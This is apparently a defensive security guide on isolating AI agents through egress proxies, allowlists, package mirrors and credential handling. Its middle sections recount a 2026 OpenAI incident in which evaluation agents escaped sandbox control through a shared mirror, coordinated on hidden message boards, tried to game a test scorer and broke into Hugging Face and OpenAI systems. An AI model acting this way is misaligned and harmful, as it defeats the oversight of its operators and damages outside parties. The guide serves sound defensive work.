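The signing key needs the strictest protection because anyone who has it can impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the private authority. The operator should install the authority's certificate only in sandboxes, never on employees' computers, and replace the key regularly, so that a stolen key can be used only against sandboxes and for a limited time.

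### What breaks it

The most common problem is a program that doesn't use the system's trust store. Firefox keeps its own, as do Java and several other programming environments, so the operator has to install the certificate in each. If the operator misses one, that program reports a certificate error, and an engineer or the agent may respond by turning off certificate checks. This does less harm than usual in a sandbox whose only route out is the proxy, because the proxy still verifies the real site. It is still a bad habit, because the setting can end up in code that the firm later runs elsewhere.

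**Pinned certificates.** Some programs accept only a particular key for a particular site, which is called pinning. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, point out that pinning in browsers did not prevent inspection, because Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the check when the certificate came from an authority that an administrator had installed. An application with the expected key written into its own code makes no such exception and will refuse to connect through an inspecting proxy. The operator then has to replace the tool or let that site's traffic through unread.

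Some servers use mutual authentication, which means they also require a certificate from the client. The client proves that it owns the certificate by signing a record of the connection. Inspection creates two connections with different records, so the proxy cannot pass the client's signature on to the server. The operator can instead move the client's certificate and key to the proxy, which then authenticates itself to the server. This also removes the key from the sandbox, so it is usually better than exempting the site from inspection.

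**Encrypted server names.** *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) defines a way to hide the site name that a client sends in the opening message of a TLS connection. The method, ECH, became a proposed internet standard on 3 March 2026. The client puts an opening message that names the real site inside another that names only a public server of the hosting provider. It encrypts the inner message with a key that the provider publishes, usually through DNS. An observer can tell which provider the client is contacting but not which of its sites.

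*Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (2026), a draft whose authors include two employees of the security vendor Broadcom, discusses how Encrypted Client Hello affects threat detection and content filtering. Firewalls that read site names from passing traffic are affected most. A proxy that receives CONNECT requests is affected less, because an ordinary program still has to send it the name of the site it is connecting to. But the proxy can no longer compare that name with the one in the TLS message, so a program designed to deceive it could put a permitted name in the CONNECT request and hide a different one in the TLS message.

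Full inspection restores the check. According to Rescorla and colleagues, an inspecting proxy that doesn't support ECH ignores the encrypted part and answers as if it were the provider's public server. The client can then retry without ECH if it trusts the private authority for that name; otherwise the connection fails. Fortinet documents a proxy that always removes ECH during full inspection. Without full inspection, the proxy can block connections that use ECH or strip the ECH keys from DNS answers.

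Blocking every connection that carries the ECH extension can also block clients that are hiding nothing, because clients that support ECH but have no key for a site send a dummy version of the extension to make real use less conspicuous. Rescorla and colleagues mention that managed networks can instead turn ECH off by policy on each client. That works for ordinary software but not for a program that an agent writes. Removing DNS from the sandbox already keeps most tools from getting the keys, although a program could come with a key built in.

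### Writing the allowlist

An allowlist should cover what the work needs, which is hard to know in advance. The operator can find out by starting with a short list, running a few typical tasks and looking at what fails. Docker's *Policies* describes a command that lists the hosts each sandbox has contacted and the requests that the rules blocked. Docker offers a "Balanced" starting policy, which includes model providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries, and a "Locked Down" one, which allows nothing until the operator adds it. Locked Down takes longer to set up, but its list contains only entries that a task needed.

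The trial runs should use trusted code and no real secrets. The log can include servers that the task didn't need, and a hostile library can add its own. The log may also be incomplete. Claude Code's sandbox applies its domain list to shell commands but not to the built-in web tools, so an operator who later puts the whole program behind a proxy will see destinations that the sandbox never recorded.

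The agent can help to propose entries. When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code includes the refused host in the command's result, and in its normal mode it asks the user about each new domain. The user is badly placed to approve these suggestions, for the same reasons that make permission prompts unreliable, so a reviewer outside the run should go through them in batches. Claude Code can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the retry needs no approval from the user if an existing rule allows the command. Operators should turn these retries off, or they may never learn that an entry was missing.

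The reviewer then narrows each proposal by asking which operations the task uses, whether strangers can hold accounts at the service, and whether the service can send data elsewhere. If the agent only downloads from a site, the entry should permit only downloads. If strangers can have accounts there, the entry should also allow only the firm's account.

Entries can also be temporary. Cloudflare suggests opening access to a package registry and a code host while the sandbox installs its libraries, then closing it before the agent starts work. The order matters because installation runs code written by strangers. If the firm's secrets enter the sandbox only after the network has closed, that code has none of them to steal while it can still send data out. It could leave behind a program to search for secrets later, but that program would have no open route for sending them out.

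Finally, each entry needs a named owner and an expiry date. Without them a list only grows, since removing an entry might break somebody's work and nobody knows whose. For the firm's coding agent, the result might look like this:

| Destination | Permitted operations | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | Requests for model output, with this run's token only | Platform team | 31 March 2027 |
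| Code host | Fetch from one repository, push to one branch | Project lead | End of the project |
| Library registry | Downloads, during setup only | Build team | 31 March 2027 |
| Test service of a supplier | Two read operations | The engineer who asked for it | 30 days after approval |

When an entry expires, the proxy refuses the connection, so the owner should get a warning a few days earlier. The proxy's log can show which entries nobody has used for a month, and these are the easiest to remove.

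### A code-hosting domain under two rules

The code host deserves the most attention because the coding agent cannot work without it and anyone can have an account there. Docker and Anthropic both warn that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data out. Docker's sample rule for package managers, just above its warning, still allows github.com.

A narrower rule has to match the requests that Git sends. Developers use Git to exchange code with a host, and over HTTPS it uses a few fixed paths, each beginning with the repository's name. To fetch code, Git sends a GET request and then a POST request to a path ending in "git-upload-pack". To push (upload) changes, it does the same with "git-receive-pack". A rule that allows only GET requests therefore stops the agent from fetching code as well as pushing it. The proxy has to use the path to distinguish fetching from pushing, and the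 repository's name to distinguish the firm's project from a stranger's.

The URL path does not include the branch name, which is in the body of the push request. If the firm wants to stop the agent from pushing to the main branch, it needs a content check like Anthropic's or a restriction at the code host.

| Request from the agent | Domain rule | Rule on method, path and repository | The same rule plus a check of the push |
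|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the firm's repository | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Push to the agent's own branch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Push to the firm's main branch | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Push to a stranger's repository | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Comment on a public project | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Fetch a stranger's repository | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

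The code host would normally reject a push to a stranger's repository because the agent has no rights there, but an attacker can supply a working credential along with the instructions, as the Cowork case shows. The narrower rule blocks the push whatever credential the agent uses.

Some software libraries come straight from public repositories, so under this rule the firm must add a read-only entry for each one or keep its own copies. Bug reports and test results use other paths, and large files may come from another domain. Somebody has to keep all this up to date as the host changes its service. The rule also cannot stop the agent from pushing a secret to its own branch, where everyone with access to the repository can read it.

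### The risks of inspection

Inspection makes everything the agent sends and receives readable at the proxy, including source code, customer data and credentials. An attacker who takes over the proxy can read and alter this traffic for every run the proxy serves. Without inspection, the same attacker would learn little more than which sites the agents contacted.

The proxy can also weaken the encryption it replaces. Durumeric and colleagues measured how often this happened. Every browser opens its TLS connections in a characteristic way, and an inspecting product usually does so differently, so the researchers could detect inspection from a mismatch. They looked for mismatches in 7.75 billion connections in 2015 and 2016. They then compared the security of each intercepted connection with what the browser would have achieved alone:

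| Where they measured | Intercepted | Of these, less secure | Of these, severely broken | Of these, more secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Online shops | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare's network (US) | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

"Severely broken" means an attacker on the route could intercept and decrypt the connection. The paper's introduction gives higher figures for less secure connections (97%, 32% and 54%), which do not match its detailed results. The Cloudflare rate is also uncertain. The first count was 31%, but automated programs posing as browsers had inflated it, and the researchers reduced it by restricting the analysis to large American networks that mainly serve end users.

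Much of this interception came from antivirus programs on home computers, which have little to do with agents. The results for corporate equipment are more relevant, and worse. Of the connections that reached the online shops through a corporate proxy, 62.3% were less secure and 58.1% were severely broken. The researchers also tested twelve such products in early 2016. With default settings, eleven weakened the connection and five introduced severe flaws, including failures to verify the site's certificate. The twelfth copied the browser's choice of encryption methods instead of imposing its own.

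These numbers are a decade old and shouldn't be read as the failure rate of a proxy built today. Many of the flaws involved old encryption methods that browsers and software libraries were already abandoning. Durumeric and colleagues also compared the products with browsers, which make additional checks for withdrawn certificates. They note that TLS libraries don't include those checks, so a command-line tool in a sandbox has less protection to lose than a browser. But the causes they identified, such as outdated libraries, poor defaults and confusing configuration, could affect any proxy. Administrators could have made many of the products safer by changing their settings.

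Official advice in the United States urges care because of these dangers but does not reject inspection. In November 2019 the National Security Agency (NSA) published an advisory on managing the risk. *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), a notice from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, says the advisory explains risks and mitigations and encourages administrators to apply it as appropriate. The version revised in December 2019 is the one to use. Netresec's *The NSA HSTS Security Feature Mystery* traces a confusing paragraph in the original, later corrected by the NSA, about a rule that makes browsers insist on encryption. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* gives more specific advice, which is that organisations that have assessed the risk and still need inspection should make sure their product validates certificates correctly.

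TLS 1.3, the current version, uses temporary keys for each connection, so an organisation can no longer record traffic and decrypt it later with a server's permanent key. NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3* (2024), a preliminary draft, describes a project that demonstrates several standards-compliant ways to monitor traffic, both in real time and afterwards. They include keys with a limited lifetime, passive inspection and the "break and inspect" method described above. Passive inspection reads a copy of the traffic, which may suit a firm that wants to monitor its own servers. It is a poor fit for an agent's outbound requests because it cannot block them.

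### Inspecting selectively

The objections to decryption are much weaker when the proxy decrypts only where a narrower rule depends on it than when it decrypts everything by default and nobody maintains it. Decryption is worth its risks for services where the agent can write data or where strangers can hold accounts, because allowing the whole domain there gives the agent far too much access. If the firm would accept the agent using every function available at a site, the proxy can check the domain name and leave the traffic encrypted. Where a site's pinned certificates prevent inspection, exempting it gives the agent access to the whole domain, so the firm should decide whether it would accept that before adding the exemption.

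Anthropic describes two ways to check some traffic without substitute certificates. Claude Code has a setting that sends its model requests to a proxy unencrypted, and the proxy then makes its own encrypted connection to the API. For other services, the agent can call a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the request. Both methods let the operator check each operation without a private certificate authority whose key could impersonate any site. But they cover only the services they were built for, and each custom tool is more code for the firm to maintain.

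If the proxy decrypts traffic, the operator can address most of the problems Durumeric and colleagues found by keeping its TLS library up to date, turning off obsolete encryption methods and making sure that traffic is decrypted only once on its way out. The researchers also recommend testing the configuration against public test sites, some of which deliberately present expired or otherwise invalid certificates. If a page with an invalid certificate loads in the sandbox, the proxy is not verifying certificates and should not be used. The test takes minutes and is worth repeating after every update.

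The firm's coding agent may then need little or no general inspection. Its model requests can go through the readable route and its Git traffic through a dedicated service, and its libraries can come from a copy the firm keeps. The cybersecurity evaluation may reach only the model's API, and the proxy should read every request and accept only that run's token. The research agent is more difficult because without decryption the proxy cannot stop it from submitting forms or uploading files, but with decryption some sites will fail, and small amounts of data can still leave in web addresses. Even so, decrypting and allowing only GET requests is the better choice for an agent that is only supposed to read, as long as the firm still keeps private files and useful credentials away from it.

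## Securing the services the agent may still reach

If a firm keeps its own copy of the libraries its coding agent uses, the agent needs access to the server that holds the copy instead of the public registries. This server is often a package mirror, which fetches packages from the public registries and stores them for later requests. An allowlist may also include a web cache, which fetches pages for agents that have no direct route to the web, and a tool server, which may query a database or send a message for them.

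The services an agent is allowed to contact are programs with their own flaws, credentials and network connections. An agent that can misuse one of them may reach systems that the sandbox's firewall blocks. An agent's transitive reach is everything it can reach indirectly through these services.

Willison (2026) reported in January that ChatGPT's code container blocks ordinary outbound requests but lets the package managers pip and npm fetch libraries through internal proxies for selected registries. This is safer than open internet access, but how much safer depends on what those proxies can contact.

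### Drawing the agent's reach as a graph

An operator can find transitive reach by drawing a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a system, and an arrow means that one system can open a connection to another or control it. Suppose that the firm's mirror can contact the whole internet and runs on a machine in the firm's cloud:

```
sandbox --> mirror --> any public website
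              |
              +--> the mirror's machine --> internal cloud services
```

The sandbox can contact only one system directly. If the agent can take over each system along the way, it can also reach every public website and whatever internal services the mirror's machine can use. The upper path doesn't require a full takeover, because mirrors fetch things on request and the agent only has to get this one to fetch from an address the agent chooses.

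Now suppose that a firewall outside the mirror's machine limits it to four registries, for Python, JavaScript, Java and Rust packages:

```
sandbox --> mirror --> four registries
              |
              +--> the mirror's machine --> internal cloud services
```

An agent that takes over the mirror can now reach four outside destinations. The lower path is still as open as before, and the upper path may also allow too much, because registries accept uploads as well as downloads. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes an Anthropic evaluation in which an agent published a malicious package to the public Python registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The firm should therefore label each arrow with the operations it permits, restrict the mirror to downloads, and give the mirror no publishing credential.

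Two runs can exchange data through a mirror they share, but a graph of connections doesn't show this because no chain of arrows joins their sandboxes. The operator needs a second graph whose arrows show where data can flow. When *n* runs share one writable mirror, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of runs can communicate. For 1,200 runs, roughly the number that used such a channel at OpenAI in July 2026, that is 719,400 pairs.

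### How OpenAI's package mirror became a way out

OpenAI ran its training and evaluation tasks in separate containers, with network rules that depended on the task. Some tasks had no internet access. Others could use a web cache with central rules, or Artifactory, a JFrog package mirror that OpenAI hosted itself. The containers had no direct route to the internet, but Artifactory did, so that it could download packages. Many runs also shared one Artifactory credential. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it contact the internet for them.

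The agents began writing to the mirror when they had tasks they couldn't complete. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get them through the mirror, but wrote a file there in the process. On 12 May an agent that was missing a protein database file left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. Their ordinary credential allowed them to write to the mirror, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw.

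OpenAI gives these dates, in UTC:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote the first known file to the mirror | |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving messages for each other there | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the mirror | A team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on the mirror | |
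| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the mirror until it failed | Found the takeover and rebuilt the mirror |
| 7 July | | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 19 July | Gained administrator rights in an OpenAI cluster | Investigated an alert and began stopping the evaluations |
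| 20 July | | Connected the activity to Hugging Face and blocked access to the mirror |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuilt mirror under 8 July, but according to the more detailed technical report, it was running by the early hours of 6 July.

### How separate runs came to work together

The rebuild deleted the agents' messages only as a side effect, and it did not change what the models had learned. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, training of a new, highly persistent model began on 11 June, when the first message board was still in use. Agents running this model created the second board on 8 July, putting their messages in directory names instead of files.

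Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this second board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, each meant to work alone. Some were given impossible tasks and searched the mirror for a way to cheat. They noticed paths in its cache that other agents had fetched, and realised that they were not the only ones using it.

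By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Wijk and colleagues, most of them were looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment that would help the others, and together they achieved things that none could have done alone. Shared writable storage therefore made the agents more capable, as well as letting them share data.

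### How far the access spread

The agents found credentials that strangers had accidentally published on the internet, and each one that worked let them reach more systems. Using 14 of these for Hugging Face, along with flaws in its systems, they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login, but they did not breach Modal's own platform. At another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, they stored stolen data in a user's account.

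Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluations.

On 19 July the agents broke out of the container that held Artifactory, took control of the machine it ran on and gained administrator rights over a cluster. They read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store, including some for its security monitoring tool. In a separate evaluation that day, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror's cache and used it to gain administrator rights again. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or products.

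Limiting access to four registries would have blocked the direct route to Hugging Face but not this second route. The machine running the mirror also needed restrictions.

The outside evidence is much better for the message board than for the spread inside OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from what they published. Their review did not cover the earlier events in training or the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the evidence for those comes mainly from OpenAI.

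The behaviour is also unlikely to be typical of coding agents. The model behind most of the attack was unusually persistent, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure its full ability. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But an attacker who hijacks a firm's agent with a planted instruction could use the same paths.

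### The alerts that did not stop the evaluations

OpenAI had three chances to act before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. In late May an internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which are open. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, and two weeks later agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

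The third chance came on 5 July, when responders investigating the mirror's failure found that someone had gained administrator rights on it. They took the mirror offline, revoked credentials, and blocked the flaw they knew about. But OpenAI says the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

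Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI now says that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. The June responders had enough information to see that the isolation had failed. OpenAI seems to have lacked a rule that such a finding stops the work, and a way to get the finding to the people who handled the July outage. Those people repaired one compromised server. If they had also asked what that server could contact, they might have cut off its internet access before restarting.

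The monitoring tool raised the last alert at 12:03 on 19 July. That alert led responders to stop the evaluations, but they did not begin until 17:37, after agents had read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese article relaying NBC News, reports that California has filed a civil suit accusing OpenAI of ignoring warning signs. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but made only 27 public.

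### Patching the mirror or cutting its connections

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that vendors and customers have to repair flaws faster. It calls repair speed the leading factor in security and praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog sells the product that had the flaws, so it has an interest in drawing this lesson. The two-day figure also depends on which event counts as the first, since agents had been reaching the internet through the mirror since May.

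The July rebuild is better evidence of what patching can do. OpenAI blocked the known flaw, but agents got out through others about 47 hours after the new mirror started. Willison (2026) found eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes for the repaired version. Fast patching is still worthwhile, but it can't fix flaws that nobody has found yet.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames the design. The agents were supposed to be isolated, yet all of them could reach a shared mirror that had network access. Horatau is too dismissive of the attack, which required several new flaws, but is right about the design. Anyone could have seen that the mirror had a path to the internet, even without knowing of any flaw in the software.

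The best way to remove this arrow is to split the mirror into two programs. A downloader contacts the registries, and agents cannot contact the downloader. A file server holds the packages and accepts requests from agents, but cannot open connections of its own:

```
sandbox --> file server <-- downloader --> four registries
```

The sandbox can now connect only to the file server, and the file server can't open connections to anything else. An agent that took over the file server might still try to attack the downloader when it connects, so the downloader should only write files and ignore any content the server sends back. The drawback is that the agent can install only what the downloader has already copied.

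### If the mirror has to stay connected

Some firms need a mirror that fetches new packages during a run. They can make it much safer, and the first step is to limit what the agent may do to it.

The agents' route to the mirror should be read-only. Engineers who publish internal packages can use a separate address and credential that no sandbox can reach. Agents must not be able to create or rename anything that another run can see. Blocking file uploads isn't enough to prevent this, as the messages in directory names show. The mirror should also hide its list of recently fetched packages, because OpenAI's agents learned from such a list that others were there.

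Package managers need very few types of request. For example, pip can install a Python library with two kinds of GET request, one to read an index and one to download files. The egress proxy in front of the mirror should allow those and refuse everything else, including administration pages, token requests and plugins. After the July outage, OpenAI blocked the mirror's vulnerable paths and restricted request types, but agents found functions they could abuse in what was still allowed. Permitting only a short list of paths leaves fewer such functions available than blocking a list of forbidden ones. The proxy has to be separate software from the mirror, because the mirror's own permission check failed in June.

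Ideally, runs share no state that they can change. Even a read-only package mirror has some, because one run's request can add a package to the cache and another run may notice it. This channel carries little data, so a firm can accept it for ordinary coding work. For a cybersecurity evaluation, the operator should fill the cache beforehand and give each run its own read-only copy. After an incident, the operator should discard the whole cache instead of cleaning it, because cleaning may miss something that an earlier run left and the next run could find.

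A writable cache also lets one run plant software that another might use. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's cache with their own, although OpenAI found no sign that any other run used it. Clients can guard against this by checking each package against a checksum that the project recorded in advance. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so if someone changes the file on the mirror, the checksum no longer matches and the installation fails.

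The mirror's outbound traffic should go through a second proxy with its own allowlist. Registries often keep their index and files under different hostnames, so the allowlist may need six or seven entries for four registries. The proxy should also check where redirects lead and refuse requests to the firm's internal addresses. The machine that runs the mirror should have almost no cloud permissions and no access to the firm's credential store, which would close the lower path in the graph.

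With these limits in place, many events never occur in normal use, so alarms for them are easy to define. The mirror should raise an alarm the first time an agent tries to write, calls an administrative function, or causes a connection outside the registry list. The operator should respond immediately to a new administrator account. Only the volume of traffic needs a threshold, which the operator can set after watching a few weeks of ordinary installations. In OpenAI's case, an alarm on writes could have sounded on 20 April, more than a month before any agent used the mirror to reach the internet.

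Operators can also give the agent fewer reasons to look for a way out by checking that each task is possible with the files and tools provided. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If a library is missing, the firm's coding agent should get a clear error message with instructions to report the problem and stop.

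### Web caches

A package mirror can work with four destinations, but the web cache behind the firm's research agent may need thousands. A rule that allows only GET requests still lets data out in web addresses, and it doesn't always stop an agent from writing to a site. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes how OpenAI's agents got round such a rule by finding old wiki software that accepts edits through GET requests. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents used such a wiki as a message board and that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks.

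The strictest kind of cache serves only pages that the operator collected before the run, so the agent can read them without sending anything to the original sites. If the agent needs live pages, the cache should send no cookies or credentials, refuse internal addresses, limit the length of web addresses and keep each run's pages separate. The agent could still leave a message on a public site for another run to read, so the firm should not rely on a live cache to keep runs apart.

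### Live mirror, fixed snapshot or preinstalled packages

A fixed snapshot is a dated copy of selected packages, kept on a server with no outbound connections. The operator can also avoid using a package server by installing everything in the sandbox's image, which is the template for each new sandbox.

| | Live mirror | Fixed snapshot | Preinstalled packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can attack | A server with outbound connections | A server without outbound connections | No package server |
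| Newly poisoned packages | Pass straight through unless the mirror delays them | Get in only if they are there on the day of copying | Get in only if they are there on the day of building |
| Freshness | Minutes or hours | Age of the snapshot | Age of the image |
| Missing package | The mirror fetches it | Someone adds it to the next snapshot | Someone rebuilds the image |
| Main effort | Patching, filtering and monitoring | Choosing packages and refreshing the copy | Maintaining an image for each kind of task |

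SC Media reports that malicious software spread through more than 170 packages in one wave in 2026, and that a later wave that year put backdoors into 32 Red Hat packages. A live mirror can lower the risk of serving poisoned packages by refusing any version less than, say, a week old. That would have kept out the package from Anthropic's evaluation, which was available for only about an hour. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to approve exceptions.

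The known flaws in old packages matter less in a sandbox that has no route to the internet and is deleted by the operator after each run. They matter more if the agent's code goes into a product, so the firm should test that code against current versions of the packages before releasing it.

For the coding agent, a weekly snapshot is a good default, with a quick way to request additions. The research agent uses few libraries and the evaluation's tools are known in advance, so preinstalled packages are enough for both. A live mirror makes sense when developers change their libraries several times a day and the firm has staff to monitor the server.

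### What OpenAI removed

On 20 July OpenAI's responders disabled 311 areas of the mirror that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory, and OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that environment. OpenAI also deleted private network links to the web cache, initially blocked all outbound traffic from the containers, and started rebuilding the compromised cluster along with its database and storage.

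OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company later removed other potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, the rights that an identity holds even when it isn't using them. It designed the new controls so that taking over one supporting service would not by itself open a way to the internet. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services and plans to add decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

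All this delayed OpenAI's research. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large training run it had paused on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

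## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did much of it with valid credentials that other people had left exposed. Agents also need credentials for legitimate work. The firm's coding agent needs one to push to a private repository and another to call the model's API. An operator can supply these credentials in four ways, which differ mainly in what an attacker who takes over the sandbox can steal.

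### A long-lived key in the environment

The simplest way to give an agent access to a service is to create an API key on the service's website and put it in an environment variable or a file in the sandbox. The agent's tools read the key and attach it to every request. The key keeps working until someone replaces it, which may be months later.

Any program in the sandbox can read the key, including a hostile library. Most such keys are bearer credentials, which the service accepts from whoever presents them, so a thief can use one from another machine long after the run has ended. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, adds that API keys tend to give broad access to a service and often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. Cloudflare considers this method the easiest and the least secure. It saves work at the start, but if a key leaks, someone has to find every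 program that uses it before replacing it.

### A short-lived token

With short-lived tokens, a service outside the sandbox keeps the long-lived secret. When a run starts, that service obtains a token that has fewer permissions and expires after perhaps 15 minutes, and passes only the token into the sandbox. It supplies a new one before the old one expires. A thief who copies the token can still use it from anywhere, but only until it expires.

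The 15-minute limit on access tokens works only if the means of renewing them stays outside the sandbox. OAuth 2.0, the web's usual standard for granting limited access, often pairs each access token with a refresh token that can obtain new ones. If the refresh token is in the sandbox too, a thief can steal it and use it to get new access tokens after the first one expires.

Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the keychain, the host computer's password store, so an agent wouldn't find them in the virtual machine even if it had root access there. Anthropic gives the virtual machine a separate token with reduced permissions for each session, and revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own login.

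The drawbacks of short-lived tokens are mostly practical. A long upload can fail halfway if the tool doesn't pick up the new token. An outage at the issuing service stops every run within minutes, and some services offer only long-lived keys.

Another standard, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties a token to a private key, and the client must sign each request with that key. NIST recommends it as a protection against token theft. It prevents an attacker who finds a token in a log from using it, but it doesn't stop one who controls a sandbox that also contains the private key.

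### A workload identity exchanged for a token

The service that issues short-lived tokens has to know that a request comes from a genuine run. Many systems prove this with yet another stored secret. A workload identity, which is a verifiable identity for one running job, avoids that:

1. The platform that starts the run records what it has started, such as the type of agent and its project.
2. It issues a signed document stating this identity, the intended recipient and an expiry time.
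3. The run sends the document to a token service that trusts the platform's signature.
4. The token service checks the document, looks up what this identity may do, and returns an access token valid for a few minutes.
5. The run presents the access token to the code host or database.

Nobody has to store a password for the run in advance. But an attacker who compromises the sandbox gets both the identity document and the current access token, and can repeat the exchange while the document remains valid. In practice, the attacker's access can therefore last as long as the run, even if each token expires sooner. Cloudflare notes that the platform can invalidate the identity as soon as the agent finishes.

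Cloudflare's main objection is that many services don't accept these identities, so the platform has to build its own exchange service for them. These identities also conflict with the network rules described earlier, because cloud providers often deliver a machine's identity through the metadata address, which the sandbox must not reach. The operator should have the launcher or the proxy make the exchange instead of restoring the sandbox's access to that address.

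### Credential injection at the proxy

In credential injection, the proxy adds the secret to a request after the request has left the sandbox. NVIDIA lists this among its recommended controls, and Cloudflare documents a working version:

1. The operator stores the secret with the proxy and links it to one hostname, such as a private code host.
2. A program in the sandbox sends that host an ordinary request without a credential.
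3. The proxy intercepts the request, copies its headers and adds the secret.
4. The proxy sends the request on and returns the response to the sandbox.

In a variant, the proxy looks up the key by the sandbox's identity, so each sandbox can have its own key. Cloudflare runs the proxy on the same machine as the sandbox and describes the added delay as minimal.

With this arrangement, there would have been no AWS credentials for the prompt in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise to send out. The drawback is a more complicated proxy. It has to read the request, which requires TLS inspection or one of the readable routes discussed earlier. Some tools won't start without a key, so they need a harmless placeholder. AWS clients normally sign each request with their secret key, so the proxy has to compute the signature instead of just adding a header. The proxy also becomes a store of valuable secrets.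 An operator can reduce that risk by having the proxy exchange each run's workload identity for a short-lived token and inject that token instead.

Secrets can also get back into the sandbox. OpenAI reports that its agents captured some credentials by getting a service to repeat them in its response. The proxy should therefore add a secret only for the exact host that needs it, drop it if the request is redirected to another host, and remove it from responses. NIST warns that an agent can also ask the user for a password through elicitation, a Model Context Protocol feature for requesting more information from users. The protocol's documentation advises against using the feature for sensitive information.

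The four methods differ most once the operator has deleted the sandbox:

| Method | While an attacker controls the sandbox | After the operator deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Can use the key from anywhere | Can use it until someone replaces the key |
| Short-lived token | Can use the token from anywhere | Can use it until it expires |
| Workload identity | Can obtain new tokens | Can use the last token until it expires, if the platform has invalidated the identity |
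| Injection | Can use the secret through the proxy | Has no copy to use |

### A hidden secret still works

Injection hides the secret from the agent but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the key permits deleting a repository, the agent can send a deletion request and the proxy will add the key. Security engineers call such a proxy a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Cloudflare's basic example has this weakness because it adds the secret to every request for the chosen host, whatever the method or path. Cloudflare's proxy can apply stricter rules, but a builder who copied only this short demonstration would let the agent do anything the key permits on that host.

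It is best to limit the scope in the credential itself, because the service then enforces the limit even on requests that don't pass through the proxy. The firm should create a credential for the coding agent that covers only one repository and doesn't allow administration or the creation of new credentials. If it allowed new credentials, an attacker could use the injected secret to make their own key and keep it after the run, and the last row of the table would no longer be true.

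Two thefts during the Hugging Face intrusion show how much a credential's scope matters. One agent obtained temporary credentials that let it read information about a production machine and its pod, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and secrets. Another agent took an identity token from a production worker and used it to read a secret belonging to an access management tool. That secret led it to about 54 further destinations and gave it an administrator's view of a cluster.

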